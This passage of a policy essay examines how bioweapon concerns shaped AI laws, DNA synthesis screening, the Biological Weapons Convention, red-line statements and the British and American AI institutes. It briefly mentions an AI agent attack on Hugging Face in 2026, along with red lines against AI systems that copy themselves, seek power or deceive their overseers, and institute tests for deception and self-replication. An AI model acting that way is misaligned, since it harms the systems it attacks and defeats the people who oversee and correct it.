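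Critics who asked for proof of marginal risk were right about the evidence available at the time. But their standard puts the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, which is harder to defend for open weights than for most products. A developer can recall an ordinary product if it discovers a problem, but if evidence of marginal risk arrives a year after an open release, nobody can act on it for that model. Gopal and colleagues were also forecasting what future models would do, and a demand for proof about present models does not refute that forecast.

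The US government mostly sided with the sceptics. Biden's order had commissioned a review of open-weight models, and in July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence to justify restricting them. It recommended monitoring them instead, but did not rule out restrictions on later models.

State law has since adopted something close to marginal risk. SB 53 excludes from catastrophic risk any risk from information that is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. New York and Illinois have the same exception. Repeating a textbook therefore doesn't make a chatbot a catastrophic risk, but a company can't excuse its model by pointing to what a rival's model already provides. The exception covers only information, so it probably wouldn't cover a model that worked out why a particular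 experiment had failed, which no textbook can do.

None of these state laws bans open-weight releases. The first version of the RAISE Act might have stopped some of them, because it required developers to test whether people could modify a model in ways that made critical harm more likely, and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. A developer that knew people could remove a model's safeguards would have had trouble defending its release if the model was dangerous without them. The amendment removed the ban.

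The closest thing to a biological limit on open weights has been voluntary. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI retrained the larger one to make it as dangerous in biology as possible. The retrained model stayed below the High level and added only a little to what other open models could do, so OpenAI released the gpt-oss models. This was close to the kind of test that Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues wanted, and OpenAI ran it because of the danger that Gopal and colleagues had described. If the retrained model had reached the High level, no American law would have required OpenAI to cancel the release.

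### Whether bioweapons helped the laws pass

A danger mentioned in a law may have persuaded people to vote for the law, or drafters may just have included it in a list. Statements by sponsors and governors give some idea of which is more likely.

Senator Wiener's response to the SB 1047 veto, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* (California State Senate), listed chemical, nuclear or biological weapons between cyberattacks on infrastructure and automated crime. The RAISE Act's sponsors gave biology more weight. Their announcement, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), used help with bioweapons as its first example of a severe risk and quoted a warning from the International AI Safety Report about biological attacks and loss of control.

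But neither sponsor mentioned biology in his own statement in the same announcement. State Senator Andrew Gounardes attacked "big tech oligarchs" for putting profits ahead of safety, and Assemblymember Alex Bores said that people should be in charge of the future, "not a handful of AI giants". They seem to have thought that New Yorkers would be persuaded more by resentment of large companies than by fear of a virus.

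Biological threats were even less prominent in Illinois. At the signing ceremony, the bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, said that the harms were not theoretical. Dougherty reports that his examples were a mass shooting inspired by AI, an attack on a water utility, and an Anthropic model that the company considered too dangerous a cyberweapon to release. Didech wanted cases that had already happened, or nearly had, and there was no such case involving bioweapons. Governor JB Pritzker talked about special interests, Congress's failure to act and "guardrails for responsible innovation and growth", as quoted in JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026).

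Newsom's statement on signing SB 53 was about balancing public safety with a thriving industry. When Hochul signed the final version of New York's law, she called it "a strong and sensible standard for frontier AI safety", as quoted by the law firm Davis Polk. Neither mentioned biology, but politicians choose their words at signings to please a wide audience, so this doesn't prove that concerns about biology had no effect in private.

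There is better evidence of an effect in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto. The report found growing evidence that AI models increase the risk of novices making CBRN weapons, as well as growing evidence of loss of control, and it recommended transparency and incident reporting. The legislature cited the report in the opening findings of SB 53 and listed biological attacks among the dangers, along with hacking and loss of control. Research on biology therefore probably helped persuade some of the people who wrote the law, or at least gave them credible grounds for it. New York's drafters copied that finding almost word for word but left out the list of dangers, which they apparently didn't need to get their version passed.

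The history of the bills also suggests that the biological example did not have a large effect on whether they became law. SB 1047 and SB 53 named much the same biological danger, and the same governor vetoed the first and signed the second. The bills differed mainly in the duty they imposed, though some companies' attitudes had also changed. Anthropic supported SB 53, and both Anthropic and OpenAI supported the Illinois bill, which passed the House unanimously and lost only five votes in the Senate. Bills with this much support are a poor test of whether a frightening example can overcome opposition. The example did not overcome opposition where it was strong, as it was to the bans on release.

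Without the bioweapons argument, there might have been no laws at all. Legislators in 2023 or 2024 might have dismissed a bill that warned only about AI systems escaping control as science fiction, and the CBRN clause gave them a danger that governments had been forbidding for decades. The argument that loss of control was grafted onto an accepted danger is strongest here, because the definitions borrow the weapons category from existing treaties and laws and then place loss of control beside it. No state has tried to pass a law without the biological clause, so the texts can't settle whether it was necessary. The nearest case is the June 2026 federal order, which selects models by their hacking ability alone and shows that, by then at least, the government could justify testing frontier models without citing biological weapons.

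## Two case studies: DNA order screening and the Biological Weapons Convention

State legislatures wrote biological weapons into new laws about AI. Campaigners have also taken existing biosecurity rules and cited AI as a reason to extend them. The main examples are the checks that suppliers make on orders for synthetic DNA and the Biological Weapons Convention. If this approach can turn an old rule against biological attack into a limit on AI, it should have worked in at least one of these cases.

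### How DNA screening works

A researcher who needs a gene can send its sequence to a supplier and receive the DNA by post. Some laboratories instead make DNA on site with their own benchtop synthesizer. Jason Gammack's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* describes how companies like his own, Ansa Biotechnologies, usually screen orders. They compare each order with sequences associated with pathogens and toxins. If something looks dangerous, staff investigate the customer, the customer's institution and the intended use, then decide whether to fill the order. Screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning down a sale.

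Screening matters to the misuse version of the bioweapon argument because a chatbot can give advice but can't supply DNA. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes DNA suppliers as one of the few chokepoints between biological knowledge on a computer and the ability to use it. Suppliers can run the same check whether a customer learned what to order from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague, so a screening law doesn't need to mention AI.

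### From an honour system to a condition of funding

American suppliers began screening long before chatbots. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) finds that private organisations took the first precautions after scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis in 2002. Some early advocates of screening did not want a law. *Double-Edged DNA*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues for voluntary guidelines on the grounds that regulations take a long time to write and are hard to change when the technology moves on.

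Suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009, and the US Department of Health and Human Services published its voluntary *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* in 2010. According to the guidance, the draft drew 22 responses in 60 days of public comment, so few people outside the field seem to have been paying attention.

Gammack calls the voluntary arrangement "largely an honor system". Its weakness is that a supplier that skips the checks may win an order over one that does them. This puts careful companies at a commercial disadvantage and gives them a good reason to want a rule that binds their rivals.

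Under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, agencies would make screening standards a condition of research funding, partly to "manage risks potentially made worse by AI", according to a government explanation quoted in Science|Business' *US launches new controls to guard against AI*. The White House science office published the resulting framework in April 2024. It required scientists with federal life science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed the framework, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* quotes a description of screening as a measure against the misuse of "AI-enabled biotechnologies", and gives 26 April 2025 as the start date for suppliers' duties.

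Nine days after that date, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which told officials to revise or replace the framework. The order was mainly about dangerous research on pathogens, which many Americans blame for COVID-19. The order's other main result was a July 2026 policy that restricts federal funding for such research (Jones Day, 2026). The memory of COVID-19 therefore probably did help produce a stricter rule on DNA, but by making people suspicious of laboratories rather than afraid of chatbots.

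The replacement framework was slow to arrive, and several groups lobbied for it in the meantime. EBRC, an association of biological engineers, asked for regular updates to the standards in its comment *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (2025). In *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation, which works mainly on AI policy, presented screening as a "commonsense" way to protect citizens while keeping America's lead in biotechnology, language that suited the administration.

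ChinaTalk reports that the administration then largely stopped paying attention to biosecurity. It argues that events in 2026, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, made people in Washington less inclined to treat frontier AI risks as theoretical. If ChinaTalk is right, a loss-of-control incident unrelated to pathogens improved the prospects for a DNA screening rule.

### The November 2026 policy and the bills in Congress

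On 5 November 2026, fifteen months after the deadline in Trump's order, the White House issued its National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, or NSTM-6. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its requirements. Anyone who receives federal money for life science research must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen orders with a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check who their customers are, report suspicious orders, and keep records for at least eight years.

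The policy is much tougher than the 2024 framework, under which suppliers mostly vouched for themselves. NIST will now test them. Scientists who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be denied more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

All of these penalties depend on federal money, so the policy does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. It encourages suppliers to screen every order but, as NTI notes, provides no way to enforce this. A later president could also rewrite the policy, and NIST is required to carry out its new duties only if it has the funds.

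Biologists gave the policy guarded approval. 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that Drew Endy saw the change from voluntary to verified screening as real progress but doubted that NIST would get enough money. Kevin Esvelt hoped the policy would lead suppliers to screen all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University called screening one measure among many and wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparation, which would also help against a natural pandemic.

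Two bills in Congress would cover the customers that NSTM-6 leaves out. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced S. 3741 in January 2026 with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. The bill would direct the commerce secretary to make gene suppliers screen both orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. It would also give NIST a place to test biosecurity tools and require a review of which federal agencies are responsible for what. The House bill, H.R. 10197, has sponsors from both parties. It was introduced on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026).

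Neither bill had become law by 12 November 2026. By then, NTI was urging the sponsors to merge them and pass the result early in the next Congress, which meets from January 2027. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, had listed congressional gridlock among the obstacles, along with the risk that the regulated companies would shape the rules in their own favor. She also saw more support for screening than most proposals get, from both parties and from the industry. The bills stalled despite this support, which gives reason to doubt that Congress will pass limits on frontier AI, since those have far more powerful opponents.

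### A letter that nearly anyone could sign

The campaign for a screening law produced the broadest coalition in the debate about AI and biology. GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that an open letter to legislators appeared late on 3 June 2026. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank that helped organise the letter, provides the full text and signatures in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI signed the letter.

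People who disagree with those executives, or with each other, about almost everything else in AI policy also signed the letter. Tristan Harris, who had clashed with Mark Zuckerberg over Meta's open model in 2023, signed it, as did Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. Other signatories include Nathan Lambert, a researcher who champions open models; Aviya Skowron of EleutherAI, a non-profit that releases them; and Richard Ebright and Bryce Nickels of Biosafety Now, a group that wants tighter control of laboratories.

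The letter's demands are much more modest than the measures its signers usually argue about. Suppliers of synthetic DNA and makers of synthesis machines would have to check orders and customers and keep records, so that investigators could trace a dangerous order afterwards. AI developers would have no new duties, so signing would not commit an AI executive to delay or test anything, or a supporter of open models to keep any model closed.

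The DNA companies would have to obey the law, but they wanted it for the commercial reason Gammack gives. He signed, and so did Emily Leproust of Twist Bioscience, a much larger supplier. Companies that already pay for screening lose little when a law requires their competitors to pay for it too. National security officials did not need to be persuaded, because they had worried about synthetic viruses for two decades.

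Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton researcher who had asked for proof of the marginal risk from open models, also signed. He is a co-author of *AI Snake Oil*, a book about exaggerated claims for AI. *AI as Normal Technology*, which he wrote with Arvind Narayanan, argues that most defences against misuse belong downstream of the model, at the points where an attacker has to act in the world. DNA screening closely fits that description. His support for it was therefore not a concession to people who fear AI, and it is not evidence that he would accept limits on models.

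The letter was also careful about the evidence, which made it easy for sceptics to sign. It says that AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures, but calls the evidence on present danger "genuinely mixed", which is a fair description of the trials. It gives the pace of AI progress as the reason for acting now, but adds that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI", and the case for screening does rest on older arguments. Some of the news coverage was less careful. The headline of The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* opened with a claim about amateurs that the letter does not make.

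The one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023 had attracted a similarly varied group of signers by not specifying a remedy. This letter proposed a specific remedy but left the diagnosis open, which is much more useful to somebody drafting a bill. Neither set of signatures showed that the AI companies would accept a restriction on themselves.

### A first step or a substitute

Some advocates see screening as a first step towards controls on other dangerous technologies. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, call NSTM-6 a big step towards the goals of their non-profit, Sentinel Bio, which wants more than 80% of DNA suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030. They argue that nobody yet knows how to design safeguards that stop misuse without hindering legitimate scientists, and that screening gives governments practice in checking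 customers, setting international standards and updating technical rules quickly.

A government that wanted to regulate frontier models would need most of those skills. NIST in particular would learn to test private companies' safeguards by trying to defeat them, much as testers of AI models do. This argument resembles Amodei's 2023 suggestion that policymakers could practise on nearer dangers before facing long-term ones.

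But the next steps that Monrad and colleagues describe are all biological. They plan to work on contract research companies, automated laboratories, and supplies of genetic material and live pathogens. A biosecurity organisation should do this work, but it leads further into the laboratory supply chain rather than towards AI companies. They also admit that screening may become less robust than they had hoped, in which case they would give it lower priority. For screening to lead to limits on frontier AI, someone else would have to take the next step.

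There are signs that screening could instead substitute for limits on AI. HEAL Security's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) introduces the letter by saying that screening is widely seen as "both pro-AI and pro-safety". Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* notes that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan names screening as a critical safeguard. A politician who backs screening can claim to have acted on AI and biology without annoying an AI company. The subject also fits well with talk of competition. A House hearing in September 2026 was subtitled "Securing U.S. Leadership in a Global Race", according to House Science Committee's *Balancing Biotechnology Innovation and Biosecurity* (2026).

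ChinaTalk makes the same point about diplomacy. It recommends adding screening to talks on AI between the United States and China, partly because the burden would fall on DNA suppliers "rather than model developers". China has about 34% of the world's suppliers. This is sensible advice, because negotiators should start with something both governments can accept. But if they follow it, an early agreement in talks about AI might contain nothing about AI models.

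The fate of Biden's 2023 order is better evidence than any of these arguments, because the order contained both a reporting duty for AI developers and the plan for the DNA screening framework. Trump revoked the order, which ended the reporting duty, and his administration made model testing voluntary. But it rebuilt the screening rules and made them stronger by adding penalties.

This doesn't prove that screening displaced the reporting duty on developers. Trump had promised to revoke Biden's order before he took office, for reasons that had little to do with DNA screening. A more likely explanation is that Republicans could support screening because of China, terrorism or distrust of laboratories, whereas the reporting duty depended on a view of AI that the new administration rejected.

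Other evidence counts against treating DNA screening as a simple substitute for limits on AI. California already requires AI developers to publish safety frameworks, and Gammack mentions a separate California bill, AB 1864, that would require DNA suppliers to screen, so the state's legislators evidently did not think that dealing with one ruled out the other. Amodei signed the June letter and then called for slower AI development in September. The Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* presents a bipartisan biodefence commission's recommendations for both DNA screening and safeguards on AI models.

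Screening looks like a separate success for biosecurity that AI helped to speed up. It would be a first step toward limits on AI if Congress or an agency applied its methods to AI companies, for instance by requiring them to check the identity of customers who want advanced help with biology. If legislators instead cited screening as a reason to vote against rules on models, it would be a substitute for those limits. Neither has clearly happened, and Congress has not yet passed a screening law that legislators could cite.

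### A treaty that bans a purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention has more prestige than any rule about DNA orders. It came into force in 1975 and has 189 member states, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques* (2026). Its first article covers biological agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production" if their types and quantities have no peaceful justification. The treaty therefore covers AI-designed weapons without amendment.

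That breadth helps campaigners less than it seems to, because the Convention already bans an AI-designed weapon and so leaves no gap for a new rule to fill. Its test of purpose also works badly for AI models. Drafters in 1972 wanted to stop weapons without stopping vaccine research, so they allowed dangerous agents for peaceful uses. A chatbot would pass the same test, because nearly all its users want something harmless. Limits on frontier models take nearly the opposite approach and depend on what a model can do, whatever its developer intends.

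Article IV of the convention is the most promising for campaigners because it obliges each member to "prohibit and prevent" the making of biological weapons on its territory. A government could cite that duty to justify requiring AI companies to block help with such weapons. But the article lets each state choose how to meet the duty, so a government could also say it had done so by passing a criminal law, guarding its laboratories or screening DNA orders, without regulating AI.

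The norm behind the Convention is very strong in the sense that no government openly claims a right to biological weapons, and those that have broken the rule have gone to great lengths to hide it. But the norm did not stop the Soviet Union, which signed the treaty and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. When anthrax leaked from a military plant at Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, a lie they would not have told if they had considered such weapons acceptable.

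The Convention has no inspectors to catch violators. States spent several years negotiating an inspection system, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that the system would not catch cheats and might expose the secrets of companies and defence laboratories. Members are supposed to exchange information about their biological activities each year, but nobody checks it.

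A dispute in April 2026 shows how hard it is to settle accusations without verification. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that Dmitri Medvedev, the deputy head of Russia's Security Council, accused the United States and NATO of breaking the Convention through more than 300 laboratories around the world. He claimed that they used AI and synthetic biology to develop pathogens faster, but offered no documents to support this. Medvedev evidently thought the norm was worth appealing to, but the Convention gave neither side a routine way to settle the matter. AI was one item in an accusation against a rival state, and nobody was proposing to restrict an AI company.

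### AI as the inspector

President Trump made the most prominent attempt to connect AI to the Convention. In September 2025 he told the United Nations General Assembly that his administration would pioneer an AI system for verifying compliance with the treaty, according to *The Invisible Inspectors*, an essay in the partisan newsletter Malone News. He introduced the proposal by blaming the COVID-19 pandemic on reckless experiments abroad.

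Trump's proposal reversed the bioweapon argument, in which AI is the danger and governments should restrain it. It treated states and their laboratories as the danger and AI as a way to monitor them. A government that takes this view has a reason to want more capable AI, since better models might make inspections more effective. The two views are compatible, because the same technology could help both attackers and inspectors. But a diplomat who has just offered AI as the answer to biological weapons is in a weak position to argue that those weapons are a reason to limit AI.

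The proposal has led to diplomacy, but nobody has made public a working inspection system. Malone News says the State Department has since described specific uses of AI to diplomats in Geneva, and expects the idea to be prominent at the treaty's next review conference. In April 2026, La Nouvelle Tribune wrote that the Convention still had no binding means of verification.

AI could certainly help people search through scientific papers, trade records and satellite pictures. The difficulty is that weapons programmes are rare and legitimate laboratories are common, so even an accurate system would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose there are 10,000 laboratories in the world that could hide a weapons programme, and five of them do. Suppose also that an AI system flags 90% of the guilty ones and wrongly flags only 1% of the innocent ones. It would flag

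5 × 0.90 + 9,995 × 0.01 ≈ 4.5 + 100 = 104.5 laboratories,

and only about 4% of those would be guilty. The figures are invented, but any realistic ones would lead to the same problem. Somebody would have to visit the flagged laboratories, and the Convention's members have never agreed to let inspectors do that.

They would also have to trust the software. Russia is unlikely to accept an accusation based on software that Americans built, and Americans would feel the same about Russian or Chinese software. Governments could agree to build it jointly, but then they would have to settle what data it could use and what counted as suspicious, much the same questions that negotiators failed to settle in 2001.

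The treaty's members were already struggling with such questions before Trump spoke. In 2022 they set up a working group to strengthen the Convention, with verification and advances in science on its agenda. In December 2024 the group failed to agree on a package that included a permanent way of reviewing new science and technology, which would have given AI a regular place in the Convention's work. The members decide by consensus, so one government can block almost anything. Campaigners who rely on these meetings to limit AI would need the agreement of every member that wants to lead in the technology.

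### Biological weapons in calls for red lines

Campaigners have had more freedom in their own statements. In this debate, a red line is something no AI system should ever do or be used for. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, met in Beijing and agreed on five red lines. Four were that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive the people responsible for it. The fifth was that no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.

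The Beijing lines are a clear example of grafting new limits on AI onto existing rules. Four of the lines had no treaty behind them, and three were about loss of control. The line on weapons connected the list to rules that nearly every government had already accepted, including China and the United States.

The wording also shows where the Convention is a poor fit for AI. The Convention binds states, so an AI system can't violate it. To say anything useful about AI, the scientists had to add their own test of whether a system substantially increases what people can do. This is a test of uplift, which researchers have found hard to measure in trials, and it doesn't derive from the Convention's test of purpose.

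Governments took nearly the same position two months later in Seoul. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union recognised that AI could pose severe risks if it gave meaningful help to people seeking chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight. They agreed to work on thresholds for such risks, but the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, ended without any. The Seoul statement is good evidence that governments could discuss bioweapons and loss of control together, but not that concern about either could produce a commitment.

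On 22 September 2025, the same week Trump proposed his AI inspector, more than 200 prominent people published a Global Call for AI Red Lines. They listed engineered pandemics among the dangers and asked governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026. The call did not specify the red lines, but its organisers suggested several, including bans on AI systems that help develop weapons of mass destruction and on systems that copy themselves without human control.

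The American government answered within days, when Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. In the same week, the administration offered AI to enforce an international rule on biological weapons. The two positions are consistent, because a government can support the ban on biological weapons without thinking that the ban limits who may train a model.

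### What carried over to AI

The moral judgement that causing a pandemic is wrong carried over most easily to AI. Nobody in either case had to explain it, and people with opposite views of AI could accept it as a starting point. This was enough to get AI mentioned in the 2024 screening framework, the scientists' red lines and a speech by an American president. Earlier warnings about machines escaping control had rarely led to such mentions.

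Some AI companies have begun to use methods similar to DNA screening, though mostly without a legal requirement to do so. They block dangerous biological requests and close suspicious accounts, much as a DNA supplier refuses an order. They could also adopt shared standards, outside testing and a duty to report suspicious customers to the authorities, all of which NSTM-6 requires of DNA suppliers that want to serve federally funded scientists. The Convention offers no comparable methods, and even if it were fully extended to AI, nobody could check compliance.

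Concern about AI did not change whom the rules bind in either case. Screening still binds people who buy and sell DNA, and the Convention still binds states. Amitav Acharya's theory of localisation, which holds that people adapt outside ideas to fit their existing beliefs and practices, predicts something like this. Biosecurity officials responded to the claim that AI might make attacks easier by doing more biosecurity work, while arms control diplomats discussed verification.

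Hopkins suggests that screening could spread without diplomacy, because foreign suppliers may adopt American rules to keep selling to American customers. She also notes that Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have efforts of their own. A rule on AI models could spread in the same way, since few AI companies would give up the American market, but the United States would have to adopt it first. Spreading through the market would be a better precedent for frontier limits than the Convention, which took decades to attract its members and still can't verify what they do.

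The two case studies apply least to the risk of losing control of an AI system. DNA screening might stop such a system from buying the material for a pathogen, but it would not block any other route to a takeover. The Convention would do even less, because it was written for governments that might choose to make a weapon and has no rule for an AI system that no government controls.

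## Whether the debate narrowed to misuse

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that ordinary people can worry about several dangers at once, but a government institute has a fixed budget and has to choose what to study. If the bioweapon argument narrowed the debate, the effect should be visible in what such institutes stopped studying. Dropping bias or misinformation would count as narrowing, but the narrowing that campaigners for frontier limits fear would have to include dropping loss of control.

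### What the British institute kept

Britain announced its AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. According to PublicTechnology's *New AI Safety Institute seeks to ‘prevent surprise from unexpected advances’*, the government wanted it to explore risks from bias and misinformation to the extreme case of "humanity losing control of AI completely". The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set four priorities for testing: the help AI could give malicious people, including in biology and chemistry; harm to society, such as discrimination; weak safeguards; and loss of control. To assess loss of control, testers would look for the ability to deceive operators, self-replicate or adapt when people tried to intervene. The institute was not a regulator and had no say over whether a company released a model.

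On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed chemical and biological weapons first among its examples of the risks the institute would study, ahead of cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The announcement did not mention loss of control. Ten days later Kyle (2025) gave the same examples in a letter to the chair of a House of Commons committee.

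The institute kept working on loss of control, consistent with Kyle's statement that its work "won't change", although the announcement alone suggests that the debate narrowed to misuse. UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute sets out research roadmap* reports that the agenda the institute published that year covered autonomous systems as well as cyber and criminal misuse, and put more emphasis on alignment and control. The alignment team at UK AISI, as the institute calls itself, describes its subject as systems that could cause egregious harm and "are not under human control". In February 2026 UK AISI announced the first 60 projects in an alignment research programme with £27 million of funding, and in May it published a report on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee.

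Even some of the social harms remained in the 2025 research agenda under other names, such as AI's influence on people's opinions. The government changed its description of the institute much more than the institute's work. The new description still hurt campaigners, because far more people read a minister's announcement than a research agenda.

### The American institute and the Action Plan

The United States founded its own institute at about the same time. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* quotes the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, promising that the two would work "in lockstep". The American institute emphasised misuse from early on. In July 2024 it issued draft guidance for developers on managing the risk that people would misuse their models. That November, while Joe Biden was still president, it set up a taskforce with other agencies to test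 AI for dangers to national security, including nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks.

In June 2025 President Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, remade the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its evaluations would focus on "demonstrable risks", and his department gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. This standard put people who worried about loss of control at a disadvantage, because they had few demonstrations from outside a laboratory at the time. Applied strictly, it didn't suit biology very well either, since nobody was known to have used AI in a biological attack.

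The administration's AI Action Plan followed in July. It called for federally funded institutions to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders, and for CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, including help with biological weapons. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* praises the plan for treating biosecurity as essential to national security. The Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* advises CAISI to be more selective in its biological work by ranking biological risks by their outcomes, identifying the AI capabilities behind the worst of them, and only then designing tests.

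The plan also directed officials to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from the government's guidance on AI risk. It did propose research on interpreting and controlling AI systems, though partly because the armed forces can't rely on systems they don't understand.

| Body | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks | Bias and misinformation | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
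| UK institute, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| UK institute, since 2025 | Yes | Yes | Mostly dropped | Yes |
| CAISI, June 2025 | Yes | Yes | Not named | Not named |
| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Yes | Yes | Dropped | Research only |

The American record fits the idea that the debate narrowed to misuse better than the British record does. CAISI's founding statement focused on what hostile people and foreign governments might do with AI, while a research programme elsewhere in government policy covered loss of control. In both countries, though, bias and misinformation were the topics that most obviously lost attention.

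### The summits lost both subjects

The AI summits did not narrow to misuse. At Bletchley, governments expressed concern about both deliberate misuse and unintended problems of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. Ministers in Seoul discussed both dangers again in May 2024. The Paris meeting in February 2025 was called the AI Action Summit, and its final statement was about inclusive and sustainable AI. Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic* notes that Britain and the United States refused to sign the statement, and Kyle renamed the British institute a few days later.

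Biologists discussed AI and pandemics in a workshop on the sidelines of the Paris summit. *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) describes the workshop, which RAND and the Nuclear Threat Initiative organised. The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, took "people, planet and progress" as its themes. Bioweapons and loss of control both lost attention at these meetings to economic growth, access to technology and investment, which suggests that bioweapons had not crowded out loss of control.

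### Politics as the rival explanation

Perhaps the bioweapon argument did not narrow the debate, and new governments with new priorities kept the part of the old agenda that suited them. The timing supports this, since Kyle renamed the British institute seven months after Labour took office and Lutnick remade the American one less than five months into Trump's second term.

The dropped subjects also look like political choices. Many American conservatives regarded official work on misinformation and bias as a cover for censorship. On the day Kyle's department promised that its institute would not focus on freedom of speech, Vice President JD Vance attacked European governments for restricting speech at the same conference in Munich. None of the institute's four testing priorities in 2023 had mentioned freedom of speech, so the promise may have been meant mainly for Washington. Fear of engineered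 viruses is not a reason to drop research on bias while keeping research on alignment.

But the American institute already concentrated on misuse while Biden was president, so a change of government can't explain that focus. The British institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, likewise said in the renaming announcement that its focus had been on security "from the start". At least one member of the American institute's staff, the molecular biologist Steph Guerra, worked there under both presidents, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Steph Guerra*. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), she says she built up the government's capacity to evaluate models for national security vulnerabilities.

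Most likely, political considerations determined which subjects were dropped, and the bioweapon argument helped give the institutes work that a security-minded government wanted to keep. The argument may even have saved them, because an administration that disliked the phrase "AI safety" could defend an office that tested for weapons much more easily than one that tested for bias. Nobody can check this, because neither government closed its institute.

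Biology also stopped being the leading misuse concern. The Trump administration's June 2026 order on voluntary testing selected models by their hacking ability alone, so if any form of misuse was drawing attention away from other dangers by then, it was hacking.

### Bias and military uses

In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argue that the focus on biological and other CBRN weapons has hidden how armed forces already use AI to gather intelligence, watch people and select targets. Mistakes in this work can kill civilians. Policies inspired by the CBRN focus, such as thresholds for computing power and limits on releasing a model's weights, do little about these uses. They also worry that commercial models contain personal data that could help an enemy find targets, and that using these models exposes military systems to new kinds of attack. They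 suggest keeping military systems and personal data separate from commercial models.

The British institute gave these critics more evidence when it announced a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science organisation. The AI Now Institute took this as a sign that the government was turning to the use of frontier AI in defence (*AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, 2025). A critic in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* regretted that the government had "explicitly cut out" the issue of bias, and feared that it would not address harms that ministers had previously promised to tackle.

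Khlaaf and her co-authors have identified a real omission in the debate. They describe harm from governments using AI roughly as they intend to, and officials rarely count their own armed forces among the bad actors. Shifting the debate's focus from terrorists to runaway AI would leave out this harm just as completely.

The causal part of their argument is weaker. Governments have long exempted their armed forces from rules that bind everyone else, as the European Union's AI Act does, and they would probably have wanted that exemption even if nobody had raised the risk of engineered viruses. Military uses of AI are also still being debated. In August 2026 the United Nations secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross called for negotiations on a binding agreement about autonomous weapons. Cutting back tests for biological risk would free some money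 and staff, but a government that didn't want to examine its own targeting software would probably use them for something else.

### What biosecurity specialists ask for

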